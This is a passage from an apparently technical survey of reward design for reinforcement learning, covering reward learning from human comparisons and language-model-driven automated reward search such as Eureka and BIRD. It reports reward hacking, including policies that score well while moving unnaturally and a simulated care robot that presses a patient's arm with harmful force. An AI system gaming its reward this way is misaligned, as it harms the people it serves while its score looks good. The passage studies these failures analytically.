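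which removes all the weights on one side of a plane. *ToM-2 Understanding Statements for Teacher-Guided Preference Learning* (2026) points out that after one such cut, the average of the remaining weights can be exactly right while the learner is still very uncertain.

People also make mistakes, so most methods replace the strict cut with a probability. The usual choice is the Bradley-Terry model:

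$$P(B \succ A \mid \mathbf{w}) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp\!\big(-\mathbf{w}^\top(\Phi_B - \Phi_A)\big)}.$$

In the first example, if $P$ is 11, trip B scores 1 point higher and the model predicts that people choose it 73% of the time. If $P$ is 15, the prediction rises to 99%. The algorithm looks for the weights that make the recorded choices most likely. Multiplying every weight by ten would not change the best policy, but the model would then predict much more consistent choices. The overall size of the fitted weights therefore reflects how consistent the recorded choices are.

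Choosing comparisons well can greatly reduce the number of questions needed. *CRED* (Tung, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) samples several sets of weights that fit the answers so far, plans the best path under each, and shows the pair of paths whose comparison should reduce uncertainty the most. It also alters the simulated environment, such as by turning grass into gravel, to expose trade-offs absent from the original map. After 25 people each made six comparisons per task, the median correlation between the inferred and true rewards was 0.97 for a robot arm carrying coffee over a table and 0.78 for a delivery robot choosing a route. With pairs of random movements in random environments, the medians were 0.75 and 0.57.

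The researchers had told participants what to prefer, such as avoiding asphalt, so the study tested how well the method recovers a known preference. The correlation can also be high when the smaller weights are wrong. In the delivery task, the true weights were 5 on asphalt, 2 on grass, 1 on path length and 0.1 on two other surfaces. If these quantities varied equally, a reward that penalized only asphalt would still have a correlation of 0.91.

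### The written reward as evidence

A designer who has already written a reward has also revealed something about the true one. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, treat the written weights $\tilde{\mathbf{w}}$ as evidence about the true weights in the environment the designer had in mind, $\tilde{M}$. They assume that designers tend to write rewards that produce good behaviour there:

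$$P(\tilde{\mathbf{w}} \mid \mathbf{w}^*, \tilde{M}) \propto \exp\!\big(\beta\, \mathbf{w}^{*\top}\tilde{\phi}\big).$$

Here $\mathbf{w}^*$ is the true set of weights, $\tilde{\phi}$ is the average total of each reward term when the robot follows the written reward in $\tilde{M}$, and $\beta$ sets how competent the designer is. Bayes' rule turns this around:

$$P(\mathbf{w}^* = \mathbf{w} \mid \tilde{\mathbf{w}}, \tilde{M}) \propto \frac{\exp(\beta\, \mathbf{w}^\top \tilde{\phi})}{\tilde{Z}(\mathbf{w})}\,P(\mathbf{w}).$$

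$P(\mathbf{w})$ is the prior over the weights, before seeing the written reward. $\tilde{Z}(\mathbf{w})$ sums the same exponential over all the rewards the designer could have written, so a set of weights does not become more probable just by giving every possible behaviour a high reward.

The inference depends on the written numbers only through the behaviour they produce. In the earlier example with a fast and a slow route, collision penalties of 5 and 25 both sent the robot along the fast route. If the designer tested the robot only on those two routes, either penalty would provide the same evidence, so the robot should not rely on either number in a building where the two penalties would lead to different behaviour.

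The main experiment used a grid of dirt and grass with a target to reach. The designer's map had no lava, but 5% of the squares in the test maps did. Since no path on the designer's map could cross lava, the lava total is always zero and the lava weight cancels out of the formula. The robot's estimate of that weight therefore stays as uncertain as it was at the start.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues preserved this uncertainty by sampling many sets of weights and choosing the path that did best under the worst of them, picking the worst case separately at each step. Planning for the average of the possible weights would have discarded it. In the simpler versions, the robot could detect lava and reliably avoided it, while an agent that took the written reward literally often drove through. In another version, two sensors agreed in training, but one of them classified lava as the target. The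 cautious agent headed for the target that both sensors identified.

In the hardest versions, the robot observed each square only as 50 numbers, none of which directly indicated lava. The cautious agent still avoided lava when the reward was a weighted sum of those numbers. Both agents did much worse when a classifier first sorted each square into one of the three known types, because the classifier sometimes labelled lava as the target.

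The caution applies to anything unfamiliar, so a delivery robot trained in a building without lifts might avoid using one, however safe and fast it was. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge this problem and suggest that the robot ask the designer about unfamiliar things. Their method also requires solving many planning problems during inference, and they tested it only with simulated designers.

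*Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan, 2018), a follow-up with human participants, had designers write a separate reward for each environment and combined these rewards using the same kind of inference. Across a grid world and a robot-arm task, this took 51.4% less time on average than writing one reward for all the environments, and the resulting behaviour's shortfall from the best possible return was 69.8% smaller. The method helped most when each environment contained only some of the relevant features. Participants were reproducing behaviour that the researchers showed them, so they did not have to decide what they wanted.

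Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, apply similar caution to deep reinforcement learning. They train a policy against the worst reward that has a chosen correlation with the written one, measured on a trusted policy's behaviour. In five environments, their method improved worst-case returns over an earlier one that only penalized departures from the trusted policy. The designer has to choose the correlation, and a low value makes the agent more cautious.

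### Scoring a reward against a person's ranking

Comparisons can also check weights that someone has set by hand. The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient, which *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* introduced, measures how well a reward's ranking of trajectories (records of behaviour, such as trips) matches a person's:

$$\sigma_{\text{TAC}} = \frac{n_+ - n_-}{\sqrt{(n_+ + n_- + t_r)(n_+ + n_- + t_h)}}.$$

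The reward's ranking matches the person's on $n_+$ pairs and reverses it on $n_-$, while $t_r$ and $t_h$ are the numbers of pairs tied only in the reward's ranking and only in the person's, respectively. The result ranges from −1 to 1 and requires no training to compute. Potential-based shaping does not change it if all the trajectories start from the same distribution of states.

In the paper's driving example, a safe trip returns 10, staying parked returns 0 and a crash returns −50. A policy that crashes on 10% of trips therefore averages 4, and the reward ranks it above staying parked, while a person would probably rank it below. The two rankings of these four options agree on the other five pairs, so the coefficient is $(5-1)/6 \approx 0.67$. The coefficient counts all pairs equally, so it can look decent even though the one reversed pair makes dangerous driving worthwhile. A designer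 should also check which pairs the rankings disagree on.

The first user study had 11 practitioners choose between pairs of rewards for the Hungry Thirsty gridworld. They picked the reward that trained better agents 65% of the time without the coefficient and 93% with it. The "expert" ranking came from the task metric, and the study did not count the time a real expert would need to produce one.

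In a harder test, reported in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (Muslimani, Du and colleagues, 2026), another 11 practitioners tuned eight reward weights for LunarLander to match the preferences of one of the researchers, who had compared 148 pairs of video clips. All 11 could see the return their weights gave to each clip, and six also saw the coefficient after every change. Agents trained on these six practitioners' final weights landed on the pad 63% of the time on average, compared with 20% for the other five. The six also reported about 30% less mental workload. Tuning was still laborious, taking an average of 44 changes with the coefficient and 50 without it.

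Individual results varied widely around the averages. Without the coefficient, four people's agents never landed on the pad and the fifth's did so 99% of the time. With it, three people's agents landed there at least 99% of the time, and the other three did so 60%, 17% and 0% of the time. With so few people, one or two different results could change the comparison considerably.

A higher coefficient did not guarantee better training either, because the coefficient measures how faithful a reward is and not how easy it is to learn from. Two participants, one from each group, chose the same weights for distance, leg contact, crashing and safe landing, but one of them added a small penalty for engine use and a larger one for tilting. The reward with these penalties had the higher coefficient, 0.68 against 0.62, but its agents never landed on the pad, while agents trained on the other reward always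 did. A third participant rewarded only a safe landing. This reward had a coefficient of 0.73, but its agents landed on the pad only 17% of the time, probably because it was so sparse.

### From a score to a training objective

Since tuning remained slow, Muslimani and colleagues turned the coefficient into an objective that an algorithm can maximise directly:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\,y \tanh\!\big(\alpha\,(G(\tau_1) - G(\tau_2))\big)\Big].$$

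Here $G$ is the return of a trajectory under the learned reward, $y$ is 1 if the person preferred $\tau_1$ and −1 otherwise, and $\alpha$ sets how sharply the score responds to differences in return. The method is called Soft-TAC.

Soft-TAC responds less than the standard Bradley-Terry loss to labels that strongly contradict the model. If the model ranks a pair the opposite way from the person by 3 points, with $\alpha = 1$, the standard loss has a slope of 0.95 and Soft-TAC has a slope of about 0.01. A few wrong labels therefore do less damage. But Soft-TAC also discounts correct labels that the model fails to explain. If only a few comparisons show that people object to near misses, those comparisons may have little effect on the weights.

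On the LunarLander comparisons, Soft-TAC's weights gave a 70% landing rate, compared with 50% for the standard loss, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Soft-TAC's weights did about as well as the participants who had seen the coefficient and better than those who had not. LunarLander's own hand-written reward reached 100%.

The researchers also tried the racing game Gran Turismo 7. In one test, labels that favoured faster laps led Soft-TAC to put a weight of 7.0 on progress, compared with 0.5 for the standard loss and 1.0 in the default reward. Laps averaged 270.7 seconds with Soft-TAC, 277.7 with the standard loss and 276.0 with the default reward. These labels were based on lap times, so the test is weak evidence about human judgment. In another test, experts ranked videos by driving style. The method learns whatever trade-off the raters favour, even a dangerous one, so ranking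 timid driving first raised the collision weight from its default of 0.5 to 2.4, while ranking aggressive driving first reduced it almost to zero.

### Keeping the reward terms separate

A neural network can learn a reward from human comparisons without predefined terms, but the learned reward is hard to inspect. *Efficient Preference Alignment via Pareto Exploration (Student Abstract)* (Liu, Kong and Zhang, AAAI 2026) keeps the weighted sum. A language model writes the reward terms, and the algorithm fits only their weights to people's preferences. The weights must be non-negative and sum to 1.

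When the weights change, the method updates the existing policy instead of training a new one. It combines the usual gradient with a direction along the Pareto front, which is meant to move the policy to the new trade-off without first making it worse on every objective. The two steps alternate, so people can revise their preferences during training.

Liu, Kong and Zhang compared the method with expert-designed rewards on four simulated robot-arm tasks, using five random seeds. The method closely matched the expert rewards' success rates for unlocking a door and opening a window, and did better at opening a cabinet door. The paper's claim of superior performance "across most tasks" is stronger than these results support. The comparison also doesn't separate the effect of the fitted weights from the effect of the new update rule. Still, matching an expert's reward without hand-tuning its weights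 would be useful, especially because the designer can read the fitted weights and object to them.

### Inconsistent answers

In *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), experts' labels were wrong 12.8% of the time with ordinary pairwise comparisons and 10.8% of the time with an interface for comparing groups of behaviours. If errors are independent, ten answers with a 12.8% error rate have only about a 25% chance of all being right. An algorithm that ruled out all weights inconsistent with any answer would therefore usually discard the true weights within ten answers.

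The Bradley-Terry model tolerates such errors. Muslimani and colleagues prove that random errors do not change Soft-TAC's best solution as long as each pair is more likely to get the right label than the wrong one. The proof takes $\alpha$ to infinity and assumes that some available reward fits all the correct labels. It doesn't cover mistakes that most raters share, such as preferring a robot that looks confident.

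### Harm that the video leaves out

The person who labelled the LunarLander clips saw only video. For a delivery robot, video might not show how hard it pushed a door or whether it touched someone just outside the frame. Raters can't penalize what the video doesn't show, and they may unknowingly favor it. If pushing harder makes trips faster, raters will tend to choose the forceful trips, and an algorithm whose reward has a term for force but none for time could learn to reward force.

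Rare injuries will seldom appear in the comparisons. Showing raters a staged injury would teach the algorithm that injuries are bad, but not how much delay is worth accepting to avoid a small risk of one. To teach it that, raters have to weigh a risk against a delay, such as one injury in 10,000 trips against an extra minute on every trip. The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient allows such comparisons, though people may not judge small probabilities well.

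### Terms that nobody wrote

Changing the weights can't supply a missing term, such as a penalty for passing too close to people, but human comparisons can show that one is missing. If the reward counts only steps and collisions, two trips with the same number of each score the same under any weights, so the Bradley-Terry model predicts that people will split evenly between them. If 95 out of 100 people choose the more considerate trip, the designer can conclude that the reward lacks a term.

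The warning is harder to spot when considerate trips are also slower. The algorithm can then fit people's choices by lowering the time penalty. The robot would slow down everywhere and might still brush past people.

Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill (2026), in *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling*, try to find the terms before fitting the weights. One language model plays a stakeholder and another a facilitator, and they list objectives people might have, keeping only those measurable from the robot's observations. The algorithm then generates hypothetical trips by choosing a total for each term, and a judge picks the better of two. On an insulin-dosing task, with a language model as the judge, the learned reward had a Trajectory Alignment Coefficient of 0.85, compared with 0.27 for a reward that a language model wrote directly from the same description. On one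 traffic task, however, the directly written reward did better. Neither approach can add a term for force if the robot cannot sense it.

### The cost of labels

The number of labels varies widely. Tung and colleagues used six comparisons for four or five weights, while Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues used 1,000 to 2,000 in their tests with simulated preferences. At half a minute each, 1,000 comparisons would take a person more than eight hours. That may still be a short time for a robot whose policy takes five days to train, because fitting the weights does not require training a policy for every candidate set of weights.

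A large number of comparisons can be misleading, because they may come from far fewer human judgments. For a simulated arm called Reacher, Muslimani and colleagues obtained about 9,900 pairs per person from fewer than 160 ratings of individual clips. This saves work, but one badly misjudged clip can add more than 100 wrong pairs to the data. The rewards that neural networks learned from such pairs also fell well short of the built-in ones. On a one-legged hopping robot, policies trained with Soft-TAC earned an average return of 1,011, compared with 2,540 for policies trained on the built-in reward, although both were measured by the built-in reward, which favours the policies trained on it.

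Someone also has to produce the behaviour that people compare. It should include bad behaviour, which is expensive or dangerous to collect on a physical robot. Invented trips can include an injury without that expense or danger. But they may describe things that could never happen, and Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues have not yet tested whether people can judge such trips sensibly.

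## Automated search for reward functions

Trial-and-error reward design is repetitive enough that a program can do much of it. The program generates a reward function, trains a policy with it, scores the result, and repeats the process.

### A search inside a search

Automated reward design has two loops. The inner loop is ordinary reinforcement learning, which turns a reward $R$ into a policy $\mathcal{A}(R)$. The outer loop scores that policy on the task metric $F$ and uses the scores so far to choose the next reward. Li, Tan and Wang (2026), in *Beyond Scripted Search*, write one step of the outer loop in roughly this form:

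$$R_{t+1} \sim g(\cdot \mid D_t), \qquad y_{t+1} = F(\mathcal{A}(R_{t+1})), \qquad D_{t+1} = D_t \cup \{(R_{t+1}, y_{t+1})\}.$$

$D_t$ is the record of the rewards tried so far and their scores, and $g$ is the rule that proposes a new reward. The rule might draw random weights, fit a statistical model to the record, or ask a language model to write new code.

For the delivery robot, the outer loop might start with a collision weight of 5, train a policy, run it on 1,000 simulated trips and find that 91% of parcels arrive on time without a collision. It would then try another weight. The policy doesn't train on the task metric, so that metric can be a success rate that is too sparse to learn from directly.

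### Evolving the weights

Singh and colleagues (2009) tried every reward in a small set. Faust, Francis and Mehta (2019), in *Evolving Rewards to Automate Reinforcement Learning*, searched over reward weights for simulated robots. The standard reward for their humanoid had terms for speed, motor effort, impacts and staying upright. They kept these terms and let their system, AutoRL, choose the weights. It first trained agents with random weights. As each agent finished, AutoRL used a statistical model of the results to pick the weights for the next one, up to 1,000 agents in all. With 100 agents training at a time, a search took about ten times as long as one ordinary training run.

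Faust and colleagues searched for reward functions on each task using two scores. One was the total standard reward. The other was simpler, and measured distance travelled in three of the tasks and height reached in the fourth, where a humanoid had to stand up. Few humanoid agents reached the full height of about 1.4 metres, but many levelled off at 0.4, 0.6 or 0.75 metres, probably because they had learned to sit up or rise to one knee. The researchers scored height because a pass mark of 1.4 metres would have been too sparse, counting all of these agents as failures.

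The hand-tuned baseline used each task's standard reward and default settings. A second baseline kept the standard reward but searched over the algorithm's hyperparameters. With SAC, tuning the reward weights beat tuning the hyperparameters on all four tasks. The largest gain was 489%, for the walking humanoid scored by distance. With PPO, tuning the weights did better on only two tasks.

When the search used the standard reward as its score on the standing task, the best SAC policy repeatedly stood up fully and then fell over.

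### Eureka and the human-written baseline

In *Eureka*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023) extended the search from weights to whole reward programs. They gave the language model GPT-4 a description of the task and the simulator's code, with any existing reward removed, and it wrote 16 reward functions. The system trained a policy on each one with PPO and kept the reward whose policy scored best. GPT-4 then received that reward and a log of how each term had changed during training, and wrote 16 new versions. Each run had five rounds, and each task had five separate runs, for a total of 400 rewards per task.

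From the log, GPT-4 could see how each reward term had changed during training, which a single score would not show. It was instructed to consider rescaling, rewriting or dropping any term that had stayed flat throughout training, and to rescale a term that was much larger than the others. Without the log, the average score on nine of the tasks fell by 28.6%.

The human baseline was the set of rewards that came with the 29 simulated tasks, written by the researchers who designed them. Ma and colleagues report that Eureka outperformed these rewards on 83% of tasks (24 of 29), with an average normalised improvement of 52%. The 83% includes any tasks on which Eureka only matched the human reward. Eureka had the advantage of picking the best of 400 rewards, while the baseline had one per task. But the baseline also had an advantage, because earlier researchers had tuned PPO's settings for the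 human rewards.

Picking the best of many noisy results also exaggerates how good the winner is. Suppose 80 rewards are equally good, and their scores vary from run to run with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. The highest score will then be about 24 points too high on average. Ma and colleagues dealt with this by training five new policies on each winning reward before reporting its performance.

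The reward function that scores best in such a search may not make sense. One example in the paper, for a robot hand that turns an object, penalizes spinning the object too fast, but the penalty is greatest just above the speed limit and falls almost to zero as the object spins faster. An engineer can spot this flaw by reading the code, which is an advantage over a reward stored in a neural network.

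Human feedback could still improve on the automatic score. In one experiment with a running humanoid, a person's written comments replaced the automatic feedback, which was based on forward speed. The new policy ran a little more slowly, but a large majority of 20 users preferred its gait, which Ma and colleagues describe as safer and more stable.

### Six methods under the same conditions

Eureka had many successors, but their papers used different simulators, language models and amounts of training. In October 2026, researchers from the Anthropic Fellows Program, the University of Edinburgh and Anthropic published BIRD, a benchmark that implements 14 methods in one framework. They compared six of the methods on 21 simulated robot tasks. Claude Opus 5 wrote every reward without seeing the reference reward supplied with each task. Five of the methods trained 40 policies per search, from eight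 rewards in each of five rounds, while the sixth, CARD, trained only four.

REvolve, which evolves several separate populations of reward functions, did best on three of the four groups of tasks. On the fourth, a set of humanoid tasks called HumanoidBench, it did worse than another method, RDA. None of the other methods was consistently better than the rest.

The quality of the generated rewards is unpredictable. In one round of Eureka, where the task was to press a button with a robot arm, all eight rewards ran without errors, but the policies trained on them had success rates from 0% to 89%. *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks* (2025) likewise reports that the average candidate fails and that finding a good one takes several runs.

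Later rounds brought smaller improvements. The BIRD paper suggests this is because most of the rewards are weighted sums, and later rounds mainly adjust the coefficients instead of changing the structure. If so, the language model is soon tuning weights much as an engineer would.

They also tested whether Eureka benefits from several rounds by dividing the same total of 16 candidates into different numbers of rounds. Using one round or several made little difference on seven of ten tasks. On three harder tasks, a single round did worst, so feedback from earlier attempts helped there. Ma and colleagues had found a more general benefit, with two rounds of 16 candidates beating a single round of 32 on both of their sets of tasks.

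### Four helpful choices out of 30

The BIRD researchers then tested 30 design choices by switching each one on in whichever of Eureka, RDA and CARD it applied to. They used nine tasks and five random seeds. Only four choices clearly helped:

- judging each policy at the point in training where it earned the most from its own reward, instead of at the end
- summarising the feedback before giving it to the language model
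- using task success as the score
- letting the language model see the last four turns of the conversation

Even if none of the 30 choices had any effect, about one of the 95% confidence intervals would probably show a clear benefit by chance. One of the four clear benefits may therefore be due to chance, though probably not all of them.

The choices without a clear benefit included showing the language model the simulator's code, giving it tips on reward design and keeping a population of 16 rewards. Feedback on individual reward terms had no clear benefit either, although removing it had hurt Eureka in the original experiments. The benchmark used different tasks and a different language model. A stronger model may need less help to work out what went wrong, but the benchmark didn't test this because it used only one model.

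### Two new recipes

The BIRD researchers built their methods on RDA, which Lee, Subramanian and colleagues (2026) designed to make policies follow instructions more closely, as described in *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning*. In one of the RDA tasks, a humanoid had to stand behind a package, stay in contact with it and push it to a target. Policies trained on Eureka's rewards got the package there by throwing or kicking it, which a success rate can't distinguish from pushing. RDA has a vision-language model split the instruction into subtasks, score images of the robot on each one and explain what went wrong.

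Starting from RDA, the BIRD researchers tried 24 configurations on four tasks. The last one, ERA-U, scored 0.21 higher than RDA on a scale from 0 to 1. It adds five things to RDA:

- the language model describes the idea behind a reward as well as writing the code
- the system judges each policy at its own best point in training
- the vision-language model gives continuous scores
- the vision-language model sees the robot's state as well as images
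- a new reward replaces the current best only if it scores higher

The second recipe, ERA-S, differs only in ranking rewards by the reference reward, or by the task's success signal where one exists. Over all 21 tasks, ERA-S ranked first, clearly ahead of REvolve, and ERA-U ranked second, clearly ahead of RDA. The order stayed the same without the seven tasks the researchers had used during development, so the recipes had not simply adapted to those tasks.

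It is less clear which of the changes mattered. The configuration two steps before ERA-U led RDA by only 0.01. The final version changed the point at which policies were judged, turned off early stopping and trained 40 policies per search instead of 24 to 30. Both recipes, like RDA, start each new policy from the best one so far, while the other methods start from scratch, so a policy from the fifth round may have had up to five times as much training as one from those methods. The extra training probably isn't the main explanation, because starting from the best policy had no clear benefit when tested separately, and RDA does it too.

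### High scores for unnatural and harmful behaviour

To check whether high scores meant good behaviour, two of the researchers watched 257 video clips and rated whether the robot completed the task and whether it moved naturally. Of these clips, 67 showed policies for HumanoidBench's walking and crawling tasks. Nine of those policies scored above 75% on the reference reward, but the raters judged that all nine moved unnaturally, with some flailing frantically.

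The researchers also wrote two simple movement programs by hand, one that hopped while facing backwards and one that rocked in place. Both earned similar scores, so training was not the only cause. The reference reward itself does not require normal walking or crawling.

The result shows that a designer who saw only the score could mistake a bizarre gait for a good one. Nearly all the HumanoidBench policies looked unnatural, with 70 of 73 ratings at the lowest possible value, so the result is not evidence that higher scores make movement less natural.

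A more serious failure came from Assistax, a set of simulated care tasks. One robot had to scratch a patient's itch. Its policy scored well on the reference reward, but at one point the robot pressed on the patient's arm with a force of more than 3 kilonewtons, about the weight of 300 kilograms and enough to cause severe pain.

The reference reward for this task included terms for contact force, but they did not prevent this. A brief dangerous action can have little effect on the total reward over a long episode. For example, a robot that earns 1 for each of 1,000 steps of scratching and loses 50 for a single violent push still earns 95% of the maximum.

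Only two people rated the clips, and both were authors on the paper. They did not know which method had produced each clip, but they knew what the study was about. Their ratings had a correlation of 0.83 for completion and 0.54 for naturalness, so they often disagreed about what looked natural. The 3-kilonewton reading came from the simulator, so it does not depend on their judgement.

Watching the robot is also an unreliable safeguard, because force is hard to see. Human completion ratings correlated with benchmark scores at 0.78 for simple arm tasks but only 0.36 for Assistax. A vision-language model was about as accurate as the human raters on poor policies, but on good policies its average error was about 0.42 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with about 0.23 for people. An automated search that relies on such a judge will therefore get its least reliable feedback when choosing between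 good policies.

Lee and colleagues reported that RDA followed instructions much better than Eureka, but they used a vision-language model to judge this. In the BIRD study, no method consistently achieved both success and natural movement on HumanoidBench or Assistax. The BIRD researchers expect stronger searches to widen the gap between score and naturalness unless naturalness becomes part of the objective or the feedback. Pan and colleagues found that larger networks exploited flawed rewards that smaller ones did not, which gives this concern some support.

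### Gran Turismo without a score

Some tasks have no agreed score. In *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo*, Ma, Subramanian and colleagues (2025) wanted an agent that would win races in the video game Gran Turismo 7 while obeying the rules and showing good sportsmanship. They compared it with GT Sophy, a superhuman racing agent whose reward Sony's experts had refined over time. That reward has eight terms, covering progress, overtaking, collisions with cars and walls, leaving the track and steering smoothly.

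In one system, a language model writes ten reward functions per round, each a weighted sum, and chooses the weights. A filter keeps five, and the system trains an agent on each. A vision-language model compares every pair of agents using video and driving data, and the system ranks the agents from these comparisons. One of the researchers then watches the top-ranked agent and writes comments for the next round.

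After four rounds, the system trained a final agent on the best reward. Each final agent started in last place against 19 of the game's built-in drivers. If it spent more time colliding or off the track than the worst of five GT Sophy agents, its result counted as last place. This rule favoured GT Sophy, which could never break it. Ma, Subramanian and colleagues ran ten searches with each version of the system:

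| Version | Stayed within the limits | Finished higher than GT Sophy |
|---|---|---|
| Five agents per round, human comments | 10 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| One agent per round, human comments | 8 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Five agents per round, comments from a language model | 3 of 10 | 1 of 10 |

The full system matched or exceeded years of expert work in some runs, but usually fell short. The best agent from its ten searches averaged 243 metres behind the leading car, compared with 318 metres for GT Sophy. Human comments seem to have mattered more for clean driving than the number of agents per round. Replacing the human comments with a language model's produced only three valid agents, while training a single agent per round still produced eight.

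The vision-language model judged fairly well, agreeing with human experts 74% of the time, while the experts agreed with one another 79% of the time. With video alone, its agreement with the experts fell to 63%, so much of its accuracy came from the driving data. The filter, which used the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient, probably contributed little, because it needed about 100 comparisons to predict reliably which rewards would do better, and each search collected at most 40.

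### When better weights are not enough

The rewards from the Gran Turismo searches had much the same terms. After Ma, Subramanian and colleagues adjusted the weights to match their best reward as closely as possible, the average correlation with it was nearly 1. This suggests that the language model usually chose suitable terms and that the weights accounted for many of the differences.

In an appendix, the researchers tested this idea on two searches that had ended badly. They kept the terms of each final reward, adjusted the weights to match the best reward, and trained new agents. Performance improved in one case. In the other, the agent finished in higher positions but collided more than expected for an agent trained on the best reward.

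Two reward functions can correlate almost perfectly and still differ on collisions, because a poor collision weight hardly affects the correlation if collisions are rare in the driving data. The agent's behaviour also changes during training, so it can reach situations that the data hardly covered. With only two searches tested, it isn't clear how often retuning would work.

### Paying in compute

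Automation replaces an engineer's time with computing time. On HumanoidBench, each BIRD search used about 24 hours on a high-end graphics card. If a policy takes five days to train, as AMOR's did, a search with 40 policies would take 200 days on one card. In Gran Turismo, training GT Sophy takes about ten days on one graphics card and a dozen PlayStation 4 consoles. Agents in the search trained for a fifth as long, so training 20 of them would take about 40 days on the same equipment, not counting the training of any final agent.

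Li and colleagues examined one type of automated reward search on seven robot tasks and found that 77% of its 684 rewards neither beat the current best nor appeared in a later prompt, so the search gained nothing from them. Their own method, ARBO, saves every result, including error messages from failed code, in files that an AI agent can consult before it writes new rewards. With the same number of rewards, ARBO raised success on manipulation tasks by 29.9% over the average of the competing methods, though its lead over the best competitor would be smaller.

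### Trusting the score

An outer loop is limited by the measure it optimises, which may itself be a hand-written reward. On three of BIRD's four groups of tasks, the methods that used a benchmark score ranked candidates by the tasks' reference rewards, one of which gave the painful scratching a high score. *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks* describes a system in which a language model also derives the performance metrics. This saves more work, but if the model leaves force out of the metrics, the search can't penalise a robot for pressing too hard.

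Even a correct score may require a lot of testing. Confirming an injury rate below one in 10,000 trips took about 30,000 trips for a single delivery robot policy, so doing the same for all 40 policies in a search would take 1.2 million. Testing only the winner would take fewer trips, but then safety would not have affected which policy won.

The score can at least discourage erratic behaviour. Dierkes and colleagues subtracted the standard deviation of a policy's results from their average. A robot that averages 90 points with a standard deviation of 20 then scores 70, below the 80 scored by one that averages 85 with a standard deviation of 5. In their experiments, this made policies much more consistent while average performance stayed similar or improved. But subtracting the standard deviation wouldn't penalize a robot for always pressing too hard, because that behaviour is consistent.

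### Rewards fitted to one algorithm

Automated search builds in the conditions for reward overfitting, because it selects rewards by how well one algorithm learns from them. With distance as the score, the weights that Faust and colleagues found for the walking humanoid differed greatly between algorithms:

| Weight | SAC | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | 0.91 | 0.19 |
| Motor effort | 0.99 | 0.49 |
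| Impacts | 0.34 | 0.84 |
| Staying upright | 0.06 | 0.05 |

In SAC's reward, speed is weighted 2.7 times as heavily as avoiding impacts, while in PPO's it is weighted about a quarter as heavily. The two algorithms may need different rewards, or many sets of weights may work about equally well and each search happened to find a different one. Training PPO with SAC's weights, and SAC with PPO's, would help distinguish these explanations.

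A search could guard against overfitting by training each candidate with both algorithms and ranking it by the lower score. That would increase the number of policies in a BIRD search from 40 to 80. It could also reject a reward that works very well with the one algorithm the designer plans to use.
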